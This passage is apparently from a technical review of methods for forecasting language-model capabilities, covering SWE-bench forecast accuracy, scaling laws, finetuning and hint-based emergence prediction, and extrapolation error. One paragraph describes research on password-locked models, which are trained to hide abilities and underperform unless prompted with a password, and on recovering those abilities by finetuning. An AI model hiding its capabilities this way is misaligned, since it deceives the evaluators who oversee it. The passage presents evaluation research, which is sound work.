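| High elicitation, early 2026 | 85–87% | 80.9% |
| Low elicitation, early 2026 | 54–55% | 76.8% |
| High elicitation reaches 90% | March 2026 | By April 2026 |
| Low elicitation reaches 90% | January 2028 | By September 2026 |

The high-elicitation forecast was good, at four to six points too high. *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5* (Kanchwala, 2025) reports that the model scored 80.9% in November 2025, and this was still the best score in February. A forecast of no change from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 62.2% would have been 19 points too low. The forecast date for reaching 90% was also close. *SWE-bench Verified* (insidejob, 2026), a leaderboard from April, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%, although Anthropic had not yet made that model generally available. The 95% interval for this date ran from October 2025 to September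 2027, so the central estimate was more accurate than such a wide interval suggested.

The low-elicitation forecast was about 22 points too low. The outcome in the table comes from the official SWE-bench leaderboard, which ran many models with one minimal agent. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports a best result of 76.8%, also for Claude Opus 4.5. The minimal agent is at least as basic as the scaffold Pimpale and colleagues used, since its only tool is a command line and theirs also had a Python shell and a file editor. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) has results from the same agent for many more models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in the first half of 2025, had already reached 54.4%. By September 2026, ten models had passed 90% and the best had reached 97%, at least 16 months ahead of the forecast.

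The two forecasts went wrong in opposite directions because the gap between simple and optimised scaffolds shrank from 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about four for Claude Opus 4.5. The newer models probably plan, check and retry without a scaffold that makes them do it. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that progress could be faster than they forecast, because their data came mostly from models that predated OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering. The standard for "low elicitation" also changes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly in February 2026, when Epoch upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits and retested key models.

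The benchmark was also becoming a less reliable measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that models had increasingly seen the problems in training. OpenAI also audited the problems that models often failed, about 28% of the total, and found that at least 59% of those, or around 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. The forecasts were of scores, so it is fair to judge them on scores, but a rise from 80% to 95% on this test is weaker evidence of better programming than a rise from 40% to 55%.

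The forecasts were much less precise where there was less data. For RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, Pimpale and colleagues had scores for eight leading models. They expected agents to match the expert baseline around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

### The best score a compute budget can buy

A developer who wants to know what a planned amount of compute will achieve needs a forecast based on compute rather than date. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score that a very good model with a given amount of pretraining compute would reach after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a usable product. They used about 5,000 existing test results and evaluated over 2,000 more models.

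For each benchmark, they fitted a curve that about 98% of models fall below:

q(z) = y₀ + Lσ(a + bz)

Here z is the logarithm of compute, y₀ is the floor and y₀ + L is the ceiling. To place the curve near the top of the data instead of through the middle, the fitting procedure penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as a score the same distance below it. Zhang and colleagues didn't use the best score at each level of compute, because one odd model could determine it. For example, one model built on the smallest version of Llama 3.2 scored 83% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, while the next best model with the same base scored 36%.

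These are the estimates for 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than Meta used for the largest Llama-2 model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score | Stable over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Less so |
| BBH | Varied hard reasoning tasks | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 56% | Yes |
| MATH Lvl 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% | No |
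| MuSR | Reasoning over long stories | 54% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Yes |

To check whether the curves held over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods up to March 2025, fitted a curve to each period and tested it on the next. On the four stable benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That is a slightly loose margin, because it allows up to 4% of models above the curve, twice the intended share. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Each curve was tested only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so the results show that the curves held for newer models of similar compute but don't show whether they can be extended to larger ones.

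On competition mathematics, newer models scored above the curve more often than expected, most clearly between the first two periods. IFEval had the same problem to a lesser extent. When Zhang and colleagues tested models released up to March 2026, the old curves still sat above the best scores on most benchmarks, with mathematics as the main exception. There, the boundary had risen mostly for models with a lot of compute. The attainable mathematics score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, compared with a rise from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of this improvement may have come from training small models on much more data, which increases compute without increasing the parameter count.

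Post-training is a likely reason the scores on these two benchmarks moved. It raised scores most on mathematics and instruction-following, and only a little on the other four. A curve based on pretraining compute can't account for better post-training methods, so it is least reliable for the skills those methods improve most.

The same data also casts some doubt on observational scaling. Zhang and colleagues extracted three components from their six benchmarks, and only the largest clearly increased with compute. Ruan and colleagues had also found a weaker relationship with compute for their smaller components. A forecast that depends mainly on the general component is therefore safer to extend to a larger model than a forecast for a task like three-digit subtraction, where the programming component has by far the largest weight.

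Refitting the curves takes fairly little testing. Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same curves with about 20% of the testing budget by choosing which models to evaluate. But forecasters can tell that a boundary has moved only when too many new models score above it, so they can't find out until those models have been trained and tested.

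## Predicting a capability that no available model shows yet

When every available model scores at chance on a task, observational scaling has no rise in scores to fit. A forecaster can still give weak models measured amounts of help, such as training examples, extra attempts or part of the answer. The forecaster can then find out how much help they need before they start to succeed, and use that to estimate how strong a model must be to succeed without help.

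### Finetuning weak models

Snell and colleagues used training examples. They found that finetuning on a task moves the onset to a higher pretraining loss, so that weaker models pass it, and that more examples move it further. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose several checkpoints that score at chance with a few-shot prompt, and record each one's pretraining loss, L.
2. Finetune separate copies of each checkpoint on different numbers of examples, D, from the full training set down to a few hundred.
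3. Test every copy and fit one formula to all the scores.
4. Set D in the formula to the number of examples in the few-shot prompt. The result is the loss at which prompting alone should start to work.

The formula has the same floor B and slope A as their two-segment fit for a single onset, but the loss at the bend, E, now depends on D:

score = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

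Nobody can observe E(D) directly, so the fit estimates all five constants from the scores at once. It gives more weight to scores from small D, because they are closest to the few-shot case.

For illustration, let k = 0.02, α = 1.5, C = 1.8 and A = 1, using natural logarithms. With A = 1, the score rises by one percentage point for every 0.01 nats below the bend.

| Examples | Onset at a loss of | Score of a model at a loss of 1.95 |
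|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.16 | 21 points above the floor |
| 200 | 2.04 | 9 points above the floor |
| 46 | 1.95 | At the floor |
| 5 (few-shot prompt) | 1.84 | At the floor |

With these made-up numbers, the model at 1.95 shows the skill only when finetuned on more than about 46 examples. The forecast is that prompting will start to work at 1.84.

The last step treats five examples in a prompt like five finetuning examples, which is only a convention. This choice seems to matter little, since Snell and colleagues got similar forecasts when they set D to 1 or to twice the number of examples in the prompt.

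### How accurate the finetuning forecasts were

Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's first LLaMA models, in sizes of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to six to nine checkpoints from the 3B model's training run. These checkpoints could stand in for models of other sizes because OpenLLaMA models with equal loss got similar scores. On all four benchmarks, the 7B and 13B models passed the onset during training, so their checkpoints showed the actual onset. One of the benchmarks, CoLA, tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical.

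| Benchmark | Forecast onset (loss) | True onset (loss) | Error (nats) | Lead factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | 3.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | 1.9 |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | 2.3 |

All four errors were below 0.1 nats, the limit for a successful forecast. The uncertainty estimates were worse, with the true onset falling outside the 90% interval on two of the four benchmarks. It came after the interval on MMLU and before it on CoLA.

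The lead factors come from a second test, in which Snell and colleagues withheld more and more of the latest checkpoints to see how early a forecast could still succeed. On CommonsenseQA, withholding a single checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. On GSM8K, the error was 0.087 nats with two checkpoints withheld, 0.110 with three and 0.044 with four. Snell and colleagues attributed the failure with three withheld to noise and calculated the lead factor of 3.9 from the earliest success. Stopping at the last success before that failure would give a lead factor of about 1.3. Someone making a real forecast wouldn't know which of these results to trust.

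Three of the GSM8K checkpoints had also technically passed the onset, although they scored below 3%. A model can get 2.6% by always giving the most common answer, so nobody would have noticed the onset at the time. The only two GSM8K forecasts that used none of these checkpoints were the near miss and the earliest success.

The forecasts also depend on the choice of finetuning data. Snell and colleagues drew two random samples at each amount of data, which took 78 finetuning runs for MMLU and 189 for CoLA. When they used only one of the two samples for CommonsenseQA, the error was 1.557 nats with the first and 0.035 with the second. Leaving out the two smallest amounts of data raised the CoLA error from 0.064 to 0.634 nats. All the fitted checkpoints also came from a single training run, and Baherwani and colleagues found that the same skill can appear at very different steps when only the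 seed changes.

The method did correctly predict which of two training datasets would produce the skill first. OpenLLaMA has a second version, trained on a different mixture of text. The method forecast MMLU onset at a loss of 2.254 nats for the first version and 2.311 for the second, measured on text that neither was trained on. The true values were 2.226 and 2.318. A developer could use such forecasts to compare datasets without training a large model on each.

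Snell and colleagues made one forecast that nobody has been able to check. Even Meta's 70B Llama-2 model solves only 0.16% of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. After finetuning three Llama-2 models on parts of the APPS training set, they predicted that onset would come about 0.15 nats below the 70B model's loss. To convert this loss into a model size, they fitted a curve to the losses of four Llama-2 models, which they read off a published graph. The fit gave about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval from about 250 to 500 billion. Resampling the data to estimate the uncertainty gave a wider range, 225 to 830 billion. The forecast assumes the same training data as Llama-2, and Meta used different data for its later models.

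### Counting very rare successes

A model that scores zero on a test may still succeed once in 10,000 attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured such rates with a procedure called PassUntil. The model answers the same question repeatedly, choosing its tokens partly at random, until r answers are correct. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after a large number of attempts, such as 100,000.

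With so few successes, the estimate is too high on average, because a lucky early success raises it so much. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and r is 1, the average of 1/K is nearly 7 in 1,000. With r = 2, the average estimate is about double the true rate, and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead would remove the bias.

To extrapolate these rates to larger models, Hu and colleagues started from the loss. The probability of a whole answer is e raised to minus the total loss on its tokens. If that loss falls towards zero as a power of the number of parameters, N, then

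success rate = exp(−c/N^α)

They trained two series of models, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, and used all but the largest to predict the largest. On the programming test HumanEval, the fit for the first series gave c = 3.54 and α = 0.29, with N in billions. This formula predicts that the smallest model succeeds about once in 18,000 attempts, which would show up as zero on an ordinary test. The predicted success rate reaches 10% at 4.4 billion parameters and 50% at about 280 billion, which is far larger than any model they tested.

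Questions differ in difficulty, so they also fitted a separate curve to each question and averaged the results. These are the forecasts for the 2.4B models:

| Test | Forecast | Actual | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

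The 0.05% error that Hu and colleagues highlight is the smallest of the four. They also predicted only a short way ahead. They used 20 training tokens per parameter, so going from 1.5 to 2.4 billion parameters takes only about 2.6 times the compute. Most people would still say that the 2.4B model can't do these tasks.

On some tasks, progress speeds up as models grow. Hu and colleagues tested models on eight BIG-Bench tasks that require following a deliberately unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, the success rate rose faster than the formula allows, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Multi-step reasoning doesn't explain the acceleration, because if each step followed the formula, the hardest step would increasingly limit the success rate and progress would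 slow down. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models switch to a better internal mechanism, which contributes almost nothing to the success rate of small models. Their only evidence is that a curve that assumes two mechanisms fits the data well.

The method can't be used on multiple-choice tests, because guessing gets 25% of answers right, which hides a success rate of 1 in 10,000. It is also expensive. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) estimate that one attempt by a frontier model at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercise costs $3,000 to $5,000, so 100,000 attempts would cost at least $300 million.

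Other researchers have tried to get the same information from fewer samples. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses up to about 100 attempts per question to predict success over as many as 1,000. This requires knowing how success rates vary between questions, as well as their average. For example, if a model solves one question 10% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, then in 100 attempts at each it will almost certainly solve the first at least once but has a 9.5% chance of solving the second, for an average of 55%. Applying the average rate of 5.05% to both questions would give a prediction of 99%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that the number of questions with very low success rates determines how overall success improves with more attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) applies similar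 reasoning to harmful outputs, extrapolating from the prompts most likely to produce them. All three forecast how one existing model will behave over more attempts or prompts, so they would reduce the number of samples PassUntil needs but can't replace its extrapolation to larger models.

### Grouping questions by difficulty

An average score can stay flat because models are improving on some questions while getting worse on others. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for this in 56 models on six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU. They scored each answer as −(1 − p)², where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct option, and ranked the questions by the average score of the models below the onset.

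Performance on the hardest questions first got worse with scale and then improved. Performance on the easiest questions improved, got worse and then improved again. These opposite trends roughly cancelled out until performance on the easiest questions began to improve for the second time, which was about when overall accuracy started to rise sharply.

One of the hard questions asks where heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models had learned enough physics to favor the option that would be right without the "doesn't", giving it a probability of 29% and the correct option only 18%.

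The "easy" questions are less convincing. One is what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. Small models gave the correct answer, 90%, a probability of 44%, but they may simply have favoured the largest number. Wu and Lo sorted the questions using the same models whose trends they then examined, so some questions may count as easy only because weak models happened to guess well, which would exaggerate the pattern.

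Wu and Lo's forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, splits the questions into three groups by difficulty. It fits one curve to the easiest group and another to the hardest, extends both past the onset, averages them and converts the result into accuracy. On MMLU it predicted the sharp rise, which an ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the same models missed. But Wu and Lo picked the onset by eye from the full data, including the models they were predicting, and fitted the curves to every model below it. They also chose the shapes of the curves to match the pattern they had found. A real forecaster wouldn't know how close the onset was, so this is weaker evidence than Snell and colleagues' test that the method can warn of a capability in advance.

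In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance took a more cautious approach. They had a series of small models answer every question 100 times, grouped the questions by how the success rate rose with model size, and extrapolated only the groups with a steady rise. They then used those groups to estimate the score on the whole test. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the average error was 1.55 percentage points across eight benchmarks. The method works only when a test contains some questions that small models are starting to solve, because otherwise there is no group to extrapolate.

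### Giving hints

The newest of these methods gives the model part of a worked solution. Van Adrichem and colleagues use three kinds of hint: they show the model the first part of the solution, show it the whole solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger "teacher" model influence the choice of each token. They regard Snell and colleagues' training examples and Hu and colleagues' extra attempts as other forms of the same idea.

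If H is the size of the hint and C is training compute, their formula for accuracy, between a floor and a ceiling, is an S-shaped curve:

σ(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃)

The curve's input is the sum of a compute term and a hint term, so a small model with a large hint scores like a larger model with a smaller one. Hinted scores from weak models are enough to estimate the curve's constants. Setting the hint size H to zero then gives the forecast for a larger model without a hint.

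The main test used Delphi, a series of models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Without hints, the models below 10^22 FLOP scored at most 2% on GSM8K, and the largest model scored 25.9%. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted their formula, using the teacher, to models with at most 10^20 FLOP and predicted the largest model's score to within three percentage points. This is a lead factor of 1,000, compared with about 4 at best for finetuning. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low.

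This result is less useful for new capabilities because the teacher has to be much better at the task than the models being tested. Here the teacher was Llama 3.1 8B, with the full solution in its prompt. The other two kinds of hint need only a written solution, but when used alone, one gave forecasts that were much too low and the other much too high beyond a tenfold increase in compute. Averaging the two worked better, and beat an ordinary curve in 17 of 19 forecasts across five model families. Some of these forecasts were on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. The solutions there came from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a far stronger model could already do the task.

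Random variation between runs was a problem here too. Most of the Delphi results are averages over three seeds. With only one seed, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

Each method can detect something that the others miss:

| Method | What it can detect | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | Skills close enough to onset that training on examples brings them out, even in multiple-choice tests | Training examples and access to the weights |
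| Repeated sampling | Success rates as low as 1 in 100,000 in the unmodified model | Cheap attempts, automatic marking and a task that guessing can't solve |
| Difficulty grouping | Opposite trends behind a flat average | Answer probabilities from many models |
| Hints | How much of the solution a model still needs | A correct worked solution to every problem |

### What could make the forecasts fail

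Nobody knows why finetuning moves the onset. On MMLU, Snell and colleagues found that the onset didn't move when they changed the number of examples in the prompt or used prefix tuning, which trains a short artificial prompt without changing the model's weights. But even the smallest version of LoRA, a form of finetuning that makes very restricted changes to the weights, moved the onset about as far as full finetuning did. So moving the onset probably requires changing the weights, though a simple change can be enough.

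One explanation is that finetuning brings out an ability that has already started to form. The onset after finetuning would then be an early sign of the event the forecaster wants to predict. Another is that finetuning teaches the skill from scratch. If so, there is less reason to expect a formula fitted to finetuned models to hold for a model that only gets a prompt.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a way to tell these apart by measuring how much useful information a model absorbs during training. As the model trains on one example after another, the method counts the bits needed to encode each correct answer using the model's predictions just before it trains on that example. It then subtracts the bits the final model would need for the same answers. Bringing out an existing ability should take little data, while teaching a new one should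 take much more. The paper works this out for toy models, and applying it to Snell and colleagues' checkpoints would be a natural next step.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) gives independent evidence that task data moves the onset. Developers sometimes include material resembling a benchmark's questions in their training data. This isn't cheating, because the questions themselves are not in the data, but it makes models hard to compare. Once the paper adjusts for this, older and newer models follow the same trend on MMLU, accuracy starts to rise at a much smaller scale, and most of the emergence disappears, including in cases that the choice of metric couldn't explain.

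This supports Snell and colleagues' central observation but exposes a weakness in their forecasts. If the developer of the next model adds thousands of exam questions to the pretraining data, the few-shot onset will come earlier than a forecast based on the old data. A forecast of "onset at 1.84 nats" therefore holds only for a particular training recipe. It also relies on loss as a measure of ability, and Xu and colleagues found that smaller models could score higher on C-Eval, the Chinese exam, than larger models with the same loss.

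Finetuning on a limited number of examples may not improve performance on tasks that combine many skills. An agent that fixes software has to find the right file, call its tools correctly and keep track of its changes, and failing at any of these can keep its score at zero. Repeated sampling has the same problem, because many base models can't reliably produce a valid tool call.

*Before They Can Solve* (2026), by researchers at NVIDIA and two universities, avoids this by assessing base models with records of trained agents' successful attempts. For ten pairs of base and post-trained models, all three of its methods ranked the base models in nearly the same order as the post-trained models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. These methods can help a developer choose which base model to train further, but they don't predict when a future model will succeed, and they require that some agent has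 already done the task.

The need for examples poses the most problems for dangerous capabilities. To forecast when models will be able to help with a biological attack, an evaluator would need hundreds of good examples of such help and would train a series of models to give it. The examples and the models would both need strict security. Evaluators could use a harmless task that requires similar skills, but then they would also have to show that the two capabilities appear at about the same point. For a capability beyond any human expert, there may be no examples.

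### What a finetuned score says about the present model

Finetuned scores are useful even without a forecast. In the illustration, the model at a loss of 1.95 seems unable to do the task when prompted, but anyone who can finetune it could get it to succeed with a few hundred examples. If a developer publishes a model's weights or sells access to finetuning, evaluators should treat the finetuned score as a measure of what the model can do now. It hardly matters to them whether finetuning revealed the skill or taught it, if finetuning costs little.

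In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested how well finetuning brings out a model's hidden abilities. They trained models to use certain abilities only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Finetuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to restore an ability fully without the password. Finetuning on one ability could also unlock others, including some with different passwords. But finetuning may be unreliable when good demonstrations don't exist, for instance because the model is better at the task than the people writing them.

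A high finetuned score is therefore strong evidence that someone could get the capability out of the model. A low score is weaker evidence that nobody could, because finetuning on more examples might raise it. In the illustration, a model with a loss of 2.10 would stay at the floor after finetuning on 200 examples but score six points above it after 1,000.

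## Judging how far an extrapolation across scale can be trusted

Every method described so far extends a trend from weaker models to a stronger one. A curve can fit the weaker models very well and still mispredict the stronger one, but a forecaster can check in advance for most of the usual causes of this error.

### Whether the task follows a trend at all

Pretraining loss falls regularly with scale, but task scores often don't improve regularly with loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of many sizes on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. Lourie and colleagues checked how many of the tasks followed this formula:

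y = a × exp(c × x) + b

Here y is the task score, x is the model's loss on text it wasn't trained on, and a, b and c are constants. If the formula holds, plotting the score against exp(c × x) gives a straight line, which is easy to extend. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, came close. The other 28 failed in five ways:

| Pattern | What happens to the score as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse |
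| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction at least once |
| Noisy | It improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear relationship with loss |
| Breakthrough | It follows an S-shaped curve, with a flat start and then a sharp rise |

Capabilities in that 61% may still be predictable. Scores in the breakthrough group improve with scale, and other methods, such as observational scaling, fit S-shaped curves. The paper gives no numerical cutoff for a close fit, so someone else might classify the borderline tasks differently. But these were well-known tests, including BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), HellaSwag and parts of BIG-Bench, so a forecaster can't assume that scores on a popular benchmark will follow a straight line.

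A trend can also disappear when the set-up changes. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of a second project that had tested ten of the same tasks. They used 200 of the second project's checkpoints, from models with 20 million to one billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in Gadre's project but followed a clean trend in the second. The two projects had used different model designs and prompts, and Gadre's had given fewer answer options per question. On BoolQ, the second project showed no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Gadre's models covered a wider range and showed a clearer trend.

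The text used to measure loss also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models when loss was measured on C4, but the order reversed when it was measured on program code. This is probably because C4 contains very little code, so models trained on it have a high loss on code even when they are good at reading. Measuring every model's loss on one shared text, as Snell and colleagues did, therefore doesn't settle which training data is better, because another text could reverse the order.

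### A simple law that worked on twelve benchmarks

Researchers at Apple reached a much more optimistic conclusion a few months later. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy directly from training compute, without using loss at all. Their formula has two constants per benchmark, A and α:

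−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy and C is training compute. The formula applies to models trained with a fixed number of tokens per parameter, which was 20 in the main experiments. For illustration, let A = 23,026 and α = 0.2, with natural logarithms.

| Compute (FLOP) | 10^18 | 10^19 | 10^20 | 10^21 | 10^22 | 10^23 | 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.3% | 2.6% | 10% | 23% | 40% | 56% | 69% |

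Each tenfold increase in compute divides −log Q by the same number, here 1.58. Accuracy rises slowly, then faster, then slowly again, so the formula can describe a capability that seems to appear suddenly.

On multiple-choice tests, guessing keeps accuracy above zero, so Krajewski and colleagues first rescaled it:

Q′ = (Q − chance)/(1 − chance)

For example, a score of 40% on a test where guessing gets 25% becomes 20%. They estimated the chance level by averaging the scores of ten tiny models, because it isn't always one divided by the number of options. On ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-option science questions, the chance level was 29%.

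The full study included 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The errors on twelve benchmarks averaged 2.0 percentage points and ranged from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. The error on LBPP, a programming test, was only 1.5 points, but the models scored so low that this was 13% of the true score.

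They also extended the formula to models with other ratios of tokens to parameters, by giving parameters and tokens separate terms as in the loss formula:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

The average error on held-out runs was 1.8 points. These runs included all the models trained with 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio in the study.

How well a curve fitted the smaller models was a poor guide to how well it predicted the larger ones. In a separate comparison, a more flexible curve with six constants had a typical error of 0.7 points on the models used to fit it, against 1.1 for the simple law, but its error on the larger models was 2.0 points, against 1.5 for the simple law. Two-stage methods, which predict loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, did worse, with errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to the second stage magnifying the errors of the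 first. A forecaster should therefore test a curve by fitting it without the largest available models and then predicting their results. The gap in scale between the fitted models and the held-out ones should be roughly as large as the gap the real forecast has to cover.

Even this test provides little evidence about accuracy at much larger scales. Under the simple law, a large enough model would score 100%, which is impossible if some of the questions have wrong answer keys. When Krajewski and colleagues estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the error on HellaSwag fell from 3.0 to 0.8 points, and the estimated ceiling was a plausible 91%. On WebQS, a set of factual questions, the error fell from 1.7 to 0.3 points, but the estimated ceiling was 51%, which they consider unlikely to be correct. That curve was accurate for models with up to 6.7 times the compute, yet it implies that no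 model of this kind could get much more than half of the questions right.

### How both results can be true

Lourie and colleagues asked how often one kind of trend appears across a large, mixed set of tasks. Krajewski and colleagues asked how well another kind of curve predicts scores on twelve popular benchmarks when almost everything else stays the same. The first study counts a sharp S-shaped rise as a failure, while the second uses a formula designed to fit such a rise.

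The second study also removed several causes of irregular trends. All the models in the main test had the same architecture, data mixture and ratio of tokens to parameters. The fits used only models that scored at least five percentage points above chance, or two points on LBPP, because lower scores were too noisy. Krajewski and colleagues report that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. The models in the first study may have been below that amount for some of the noisy and trendless tasks, but nobody has tested this.

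The data mixture strongly affected which benchmarks had a predictable trend. In the main experiments, 15% of the training tokens were code and 10% were worked maths problems. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 alone, the formula still fitted eight benchmarks well, but scores on code and maths stayed near chance. So a benchmark that improves predictably for one developer can show no trend for another who trains on different data.

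Krajewski and colleagues' result is therefore useful to a developer who has a series of similar models, all clearly above chance, and wants to predict how the next one will perform. It is much less useful to an evaluator who wants to know when a new capability will appear, because the formula can't be fitted until the capability has started to appear. They studied only pretraining and didn't test what happens when a developer then trains the model to follow instructions. They also didn't test whether the same curve holds for other architectures, such as mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

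Some evidence supports longer extrapolations. Krajewski and colleagues point out that OpenAI used a similar law to predict GPT-4's average log pass rate on HumanEval problems from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. Success on individual problems didn't always rise with scale, even though the average did. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that researchers had not tested the earlier methods on harder tasks like graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

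Another response to the variety of trends is to learn the prediction from data rather than choose a formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple formula can describe all tasks, since some scores level off or get worse with scale. It trains a neural network to predict a model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped curves. This approach helps when nobody knows which formula suits a task, but its errors are harder to explain.

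### Whether the small models were well trained

A small model can perform badly because it is small or because its developer chose poor hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate and batch size. If the small models in a series have worse hyperparameters than the larger ones, part of the apparent benefit of scale comes from the better hyperparameters.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured how much this matters for forecasts of pretraining loss. They trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters, trying many random combinations of seven hyperparameters at each size. They then fitted a loss formula like Hoffmann and colleagues' to the best results and tested it on a model with 268 million parameters.

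| Configurations tried at each size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No scaling law visible |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate the law reliably |
| 64 | Law clearly visible, but weak predictions |
| 256 | Accurate law |

Small models need more tuning because fewer configurations work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of finding at least one such configuration for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. The smaller model needs 16 tries to reach 73%.

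Other choices mattered less. Different ways of counting parameters gave similar results. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training reduced the squared error on the test model by 98%, but the law was recognisable without it.

A developer who already knows roughly which settings work would need fewer than 256 configurations. Lourie and colleagues drew learning rates from a range whose highest value was 10,000 times the lowest, so many of their configurations were bound to be poor. Krajewski and colleagues tuned a small model and used a standard rule to carry its learning rate over to the other sizes, and their forecasts were still fairly accurate. Their smallest models were also about ten times larger than the smallest that Lourie and colleagues used. Observational scaling has a different problem, because its models come from many developers who tuned them to different and mostly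 unknown standards.

Small models take little enough compute to tune thoroughly. If tokens increase in proportion to parameters, the compute for a run grows with the square of the model's size. One run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million.

### How extrapolation magnifies errors

Lourie and colleagues also worked out how an error at one model size affects the forecast. They took the simplest case, in which the lowest achievable loss is known. The logarithm of the remaining loss then forms a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size, and the forecast is a weighted sum of the measurements. The weight of each measurement is

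h = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u − ū)/S

K is the number of measured sizes, u is the logarithm of a measured size, u* is the logarithm of the size the prediction is for, ū is the average of u over the measured sizes, and S is the sum of the squared distances of the u values from ū.

Suppose a forecaster measures four sizes, each twice the last, and one measurement of the remaining loss is 1% too high. The formula gives the following changes in the forecast:

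| Size with the error | Forecast for 268 million parameters | Forecast for 34 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 1.1% too low | 3.2% too low |
| 8 million | 0.2% too low | 0.9% too low |
| 17 million | 0.7% too high | 1.4% too high |
| 34 million | 1.6% too high | 3.7% too high |

Errors at either end of the fitted range affect the forecast most, and their effect grows with the distance extrapolated. Poor tuning of the smallest model makes the line too steep and the forecast for the large model too optimistic, while poor tuning of the largest model in the fit makes the forecast too pessimistic.

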